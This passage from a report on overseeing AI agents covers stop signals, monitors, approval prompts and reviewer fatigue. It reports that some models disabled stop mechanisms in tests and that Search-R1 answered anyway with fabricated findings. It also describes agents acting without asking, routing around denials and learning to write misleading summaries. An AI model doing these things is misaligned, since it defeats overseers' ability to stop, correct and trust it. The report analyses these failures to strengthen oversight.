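Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, studied a different message and used newer models. Their agents answered factual questions by searching a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, from which the experimenters had removed the passages containing the answer. An ordinary search tool then returned irrelevant passages, and agents often based a wrong answer on them. A modified tool instead returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the collection might not contain the information.

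The study shows whether an agent pays more attention to a message from a tool or to a standing instruction from the developer. It can't show whether the agents would obey an order to stop working, because nobody gave them one and saying "unknown" took no effort. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions to which each agent replied "unknown" or an equivalent, averaged over two sets of questions (257 and 300).

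| Agent | Ordinary tool | Ordinary tool, with a standing instruction to say "unknown" without evidence | Tool reports no reliable results | Tool also suggests another search or answering "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
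| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | 1% | 5% |

The first three agents responded far more to the tool than to the standing instruction. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded more to the instruction, but even that had only a modest effect. The OpenAI models Munirathinam tested overlooked a notice in a command's output but always mentioned one placed in the conversation. A developer therefore can't assume that the best place for a signal with one model will suit the next.

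Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had some reason to ignore the tool. The message reported a failed search but didn't forbid an answer, and the two models answered correctly from memory about 39% of the time. When the standing instruction made Opus 5.5 more cautious, its wrong answers fell from 51% to 47%, but its right answers fell from 41% to 26%. Obeying a signal can do more harm than good if the agent has information the sender lacks. The overseer may still prefer obedience because she often can't tell a right answer from a confident wrong one.

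Search-R1 shows how training can affect an agent's response to a refusal signal. Its developers rewarded it only for correct answers, so answering "unknown" never earned a reward. When the tool declined, Search-R1 searched more, then answered anyway. In 72% of the runs where that answer was wrong, its reasoning included a finding it had never seen. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks might likewise keep working after being told to stop, though this study didn't test that.

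Wording also made a difference. Haiku 4.5 said "unknown" far more often when the message suggested doing so, but a mild warning placed above irrelevant passages had almost no effect on it. The warnings in Munirathinam's study also had no measurable effect. An overseer who wants an agent to stop should tell it to stop instead of saying that she has concerns.

### What the law and developers require

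Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but an assistant that tidies a private inbox would probably fall outside the requirement. The article doesn't say whether the stop has to work without the model's cooperation, but a person couldn't reliably halt a system that was able to keep running after the button was pressed.

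Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 14 may therefore not bind most providers until those dates.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that enforces stops in the company's own research, halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), explains the mechanism. Every time a job requests more output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if someone has stopped the job. The delay arises because the software keeps recent permissions in temporary storage.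 OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. A job therefore needs continuing permission, much as handling in the Vienna trial was meant to continue only while the dog stayed on its mat. This protects against a model that tries to avoid being stopped by disabling the stop mechanism, as some did in Schlatter and colleagues' tests.

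The system covers all of OpenAI's research with its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. Its public products have separate ways to shut a model down. OpenAI's staff control the shutdown in both cases, so a customer in Yue's position could not use it directly.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, includes such controls in a wider scheme covering research, staff use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains these models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Nobody has to decide to stop the job at that moment, because someone set the rule in advance.

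Microsoft's approach relies more on the model itself. Microsoft intends its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code ranks human control above finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the code, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

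That rule addresses the behaviour of the OpenAI models that finished their checks before mentioning the halt. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a written rule doesn't show that a model will follow it. Microsoft could test its models as Munirathinam did, with longer tasks and steps that have real consequences. Even a good result would only be a reason to expect the models to defer in similar situations, while an enforced stop doesn't depend on the model having learned the rule.

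### Knowing when to stop an agent

Yue knew she wanted the agent to stop because its commands appeared in the chat and deleting an inbox without permission is obviously wrong. But an overseer whose agent is rewriting a database may see hundreds of commands and not know which one is the mistake.

The damage an agent does before it stops depends on how fast it works and on three delays:

damage = damage per second × (time to notice + time to send the signal + time for the stop to take effect)

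Once a stop is reasonably quick and reliable, noticing the problem sooner helps more than a faster stop. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes one email a second. Its overseer notices after five minutes and takes 10 seconds to find the stop button, and the agent halts 35 seconds after she presses it. She loses 345 emails. An instant stop would reduce the loss to 310, but noticing after one minute would reduce it to 105 even with the slower stop.

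OpenAI relies partly on AI models to detect problems in other models. According to 凤凰网, these monitors examine the reasoning and actions of models in training, and raise an alarm or pause the job, depending on the risk. OpenAI explains that checking one action at a time isn't enough for agents that work for hours or days, since each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Its monitor for long-running agents therefore reviews the entire run. It can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

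A paused agent needs a start signal from the user before it continues, which gives her time to ask somebody else. But she still has to judge whether the alarm was false, and may have only the agent's explanation to help her.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which its model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and OpenAI judged everything they missed as low severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often. As with a horse's mistaken refusals, too many false alarms could lead users to dismiss the real ones.

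Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for signs of malfunction and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are sensible while a trained person can still follow what the system does. They help less when no amount of training would let the overseer follow it, although she still benefits from having the authority to stop the system without giving reasons.

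An agent could also recognise for itself when to stop. Bonagiri and colleagues, whose work Munirathinam describes, explicitly told agents to quit when they weren't confident. This made the agents safer and almost no less helpful. However, the instruction would do little to stop an overconfident agent.

An automatic limit doesn't require the person or the agent to judge when to stop. If Yue's email account had allowed the agent 20 deletions and then blocked it until she renewed the permission, she would have lost at most 20 emails, even with her phone switched off. A dentist who always stops at the count of 10 protects patients in the same way. A lower limit would protect Yue better, but she would have to renew the permission more often, and people who repeatedly have to approve an agent's work tend to stop reading what they approve.

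## People asked to approve an AI agent's actions one by one

An approval prompt is an AI agent's request for permission to take one action, such as deleting a file or booking a taxi. It works as a start signal because the software around the agent blocks the action until the user clicks "allow". Such a prompt would have protected the bookkeeper during her meeting, but it may not protect her when she is at her desk with forty prompts to answer.

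In a typical agent, the program surrounding the language model compares each proposed command with a list of rules. It runs some commands, blocks others and asks the user about the rest. The user can usually allow a command once, allow every command of that kind from then on, or deny it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's programming agent asked by default before every file change and system command, so users couldn't start a large task and leave it running unattended.

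Approval prompts don't always appear when users expect them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Under a setting called "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created a draft email without asking, and said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT asked about every action covered by a permission, but its agent mode, which uses a remote browser, didn't let users approve or deny anything. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, let users grant access to a folder but not withdraw it from that session, although assent is meant to be continuing agreement.

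### Why a click may not be assent

Approval prompts often don't give users even the minimal understanding that assent requires, because they show a command instead of its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to replace one word in a file. OpenAI's Codex asked the user to approve a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. Short commands can be just as opaque, since a user who approves "python3 setup.py" would have to open the file to learn what she is approving.

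Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of programming agents misusing files or being open to such misuse. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide (some reports involved both). Model mistakes, a factor in 168 reports, and failures in the surrounding program, a factor in 218, were both more common.

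These reports can't show how dangerous it is to switch the prompts off, because people rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong. Automatic approval was a factor in 28% of the reports. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions with its agent start with permission checks bypassed. The two figures cover different products and periods, but they don't suggest that automatic approval is especially common among the failures.

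### How often people say yes

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes before the work starts, so it is easier to judge and change. Some of those rejections may just be requests for improvements.

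To see whether people catch dangerous commands, a research vendor working for Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a programming task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Even fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, which made them a weak veto. They may have cared less than usual because they were working on somebody else's project in a test environment. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check.

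Practitioners' accounts are consistent with these figures. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

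In the survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests, and 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during a task. Anthropic has likewise found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. These users may be relying on interrupting the agent instead of approving each action beforehand, which works only while they are watching.

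### A simulated day with seven overreaches

If prompts wear people down, letting them decide in advance what to allow seems sensible. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same day, from sorting the morning's email to a trip to the airport.

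The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's request, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreaches, meaning they went beyond the request, such as reading the user's private messages to fill in details. Participants saw a plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient, and used one of three designs.

- With action-by-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.

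- With automated review, a model had already let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaches, to the 44 people in this group.

- With standing rules, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

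The automated reviewer in this experiment never blocked anything itself, so in the first two groups people made the final decision about every overreach.

| | Action-by-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaches blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

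After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than action-by-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups allowed most necessary actions. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time.

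Yan assigned the first participants at random, then recruited 19 more for the standing-rules group alone. Without those 19, the differences are slightly larger (25 and 19 points), so the late recruits don't explain the result.

### Why the rules didn't help

Yan planned the comparisons of overreach, prompts and time before collecting the data. The analyses of which rules people chose, how each action got through and how often people approved it are exploratory, so they can suggest an explanation but not confirm one.

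Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they postponed most of their decisions. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaches in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

The next table shows how often people approved each overreach when a prompt asked them about it.

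| Overreach | Action-by-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
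| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column could be high partly because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so weren't asked. But that can't fully explain it, because even counting automatic decisions, 60% of overreaches went ahead in the standing-rules group, compared with 40% under action-by-action approval. Perhaps people who had set their own rules assumed that anything still reaching them had passed a check, but Yan's data can't show whether they did. A follow-up could set every category to "ask" for some participants and let others choose. If only those who chose approved more, writing the rules would be the likely cause.

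Approving an overreach isn't always a mistake. Someone may be glad of travel insurance she didn't ask for, and nearly everybody was happy for the assistant to call the airport. Approvals that contradict a participant's earlier answers are a better sign of trouble. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group had said before the day began that the assistant should never do something, set the category to "ask", and later got a prompt about it. Participants approved 24 of these prompts. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but a refusal made calmly in advance often didn't hold once the assistant asked.

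The 16 "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions, because deleting a duplicate itinerary and deleting an old timesheet fell into the same category. The exception was private information, where "never" would have blocked both overreaches and nothing useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for it, though they couldn't know in advance which requests would come.

The experiment lasted about 11 minutes, nobody's money or messages were at risk, and the designs differed in several ways. It also gives little support to the idea that more prompts lead to worse decisions, because the group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach, though eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, but this is poor evidence that they had control, as it was for the dental patients.

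### What a denial covers

When a user denies one command, the agent may look for another way to do the same job. This is often what the user wants, for example if the agent can finish without a sensitive file. But one practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, saw the agent carry on without asking, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

Salerno and colleagues recommend giving people separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach. "You may not read my password file" still allows the agent to get the password elsewhere, while "do nothing that needs my password" rules that out. Approval prompts could offer the two refusals as separate buttons.

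In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, an automated check replaces most approval prompts. When the check blocks an action, the agent is told to find a safer path without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and hand the decision to a person. Without this limit, an agent could keep proposing variations until one got through, just as a researcher could ask a reluctant child every day until the child agreed.

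### Attention as a limited budget

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that a system that asks its reviewer to approve 500 of an agent's actions a day may be less safe than one that asks about only five. Each unnecessary request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer may be clicking "approve" out of habit and let a dangerous action through.

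Turan turns this into a model. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a capacity of *C* reviews, after which her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability at review *n* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, she is 60% reliable at her forty-fifth review and 20% reliable from her sixty-fifth onward. Turan applied the model to 125 programming actions that an automated scorer had ranked by risk. Sending all of them to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending her only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, sending everything let 39% through, while the best setting, sending the riskiest 72%, let 22% through.

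No human reviewers took part. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and calls for a study of real people. The set of actions is also unusual because two thirds of them needed approval or blocking, whereas most of what a working agent does is probably harmless.

Asking a reviewer to approve fewer actions helps only if the filter that selects them picks out enough of the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and dangerous ones are equally likely to occur at any point. Under Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 100 will miss about 44% of the dangerous ones. If a filter sends her only 25 actions, she judges all of them correctly but never sees the dangerous ones it leaves out. The filter therefore has to send her more than about 56% of the dangerous actions for her to miss fewer than she would by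 reviewing everything.

In the tests on paid programmers, refusals fell as the prompts accumulated, as in the model, but they started at about 17% rather than the model's 100%. If real reviewers refuse so rarely even before they tire, protecting their attention will help little unless the prompts also become easier to judge.

### How agents can wear down human review

Long-term use may harm oversight more than a single afternoon's fatigue does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in. An engineer who has approved an agent's code for a year may no longer know the program well enough to notice a bad change.

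The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback and may treat approval as a sign of success. A tired overseer tends to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If her approvals are used in training, the agent can learn, without anyone intending it, to produce confident summaries that leave out complications, which makes the next decision harder to get right.

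Most of the paper's evidence comes from research on automation and on people using chatbots, and it does not show the whole loop in a working agent. But the risk is still a reason for developers not to treat clicks as preferences. Salerno and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their interviews, in which people described approving requests because they were tired or had a deadline.

### Proposed remedies

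A common proposal is to require approval only at important points. Singapore's government framework for AI agents lists four: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites, asked for approval before taking actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Claude Code users were more willing to reject plans than individual actions, which suggests that people engage more when they have fewer, larger decisions to make, but no trial covered here shows that they catch dangerous actions more often.

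Some proposals would also relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but it is hard to decide how much evidence to require. An agent that has taken 300 actions without a serious mistake could still have a true error rate of almost 1%, which at 100 actions a day means about one serious mistake a day. The record is even weaker evidence if people approved the actions without reading them.

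The evidence is strongest for automated checks. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid programmers. The human testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding them would have helped very little. But an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite their history.

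Since August 2026, this check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. When these users say nothing, an action now goes ahead unless the software blocks it, whereas before it waited for their approval. This may well be safer than showing prompts that people don't read, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Another remedy is to let the agent work first and ask the user to approve the results before they become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area. The user sees which files the agent changed, deleted or renamed, and only the user can decide whether to keep the changes. The agent's work still needs approval to take effect, but the user reviews its effects instead of its commands. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed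 and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. A user could still approve a bad batch without reading it. A password leak can't be undone, so the system prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists remedies aimed at the overseer. Some deliberately slow her down, for example by asking her to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. The supporting research, on people who use AI advice to make decisions, suggests that they may dislike the designs that make them less dependent on it. Others are breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, which the paper bases on research into fatigue and automation, not on trials with AI agents.

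Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic's test with paid programmers was in effect a large trial of this method, and it revealed a weakness that didn't show in an approval rate of 97%. An overseer who misses an error could take a break or be retrained. The paper warns that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge staff. An overseer who fears for her job has a reason to refuse too much, which would make her refusals less informative.

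The paper also recommends that an agent's work be approved by someone who doesn't benefit from the approval, as a child in state care gets an independent advocate. This would remove some of the pressure on an overseer who needs the work finished soon, but she would then depend on a colleague who may know the task less well.

Yan suggests improving standing rules instead of abandoning them. Before a user chooses "ask", the software could show her examples of the prompts she will get. It could also let her set narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one colleague but asking about new recipients, and make one-time exceptions to a "never". For actions the user can reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown during which she can cancel. She would then signal to stop an action instead of to start it, so a countdown suits moving an advertisement to the bin better than paying forty suppliers while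 she is in a meeting.
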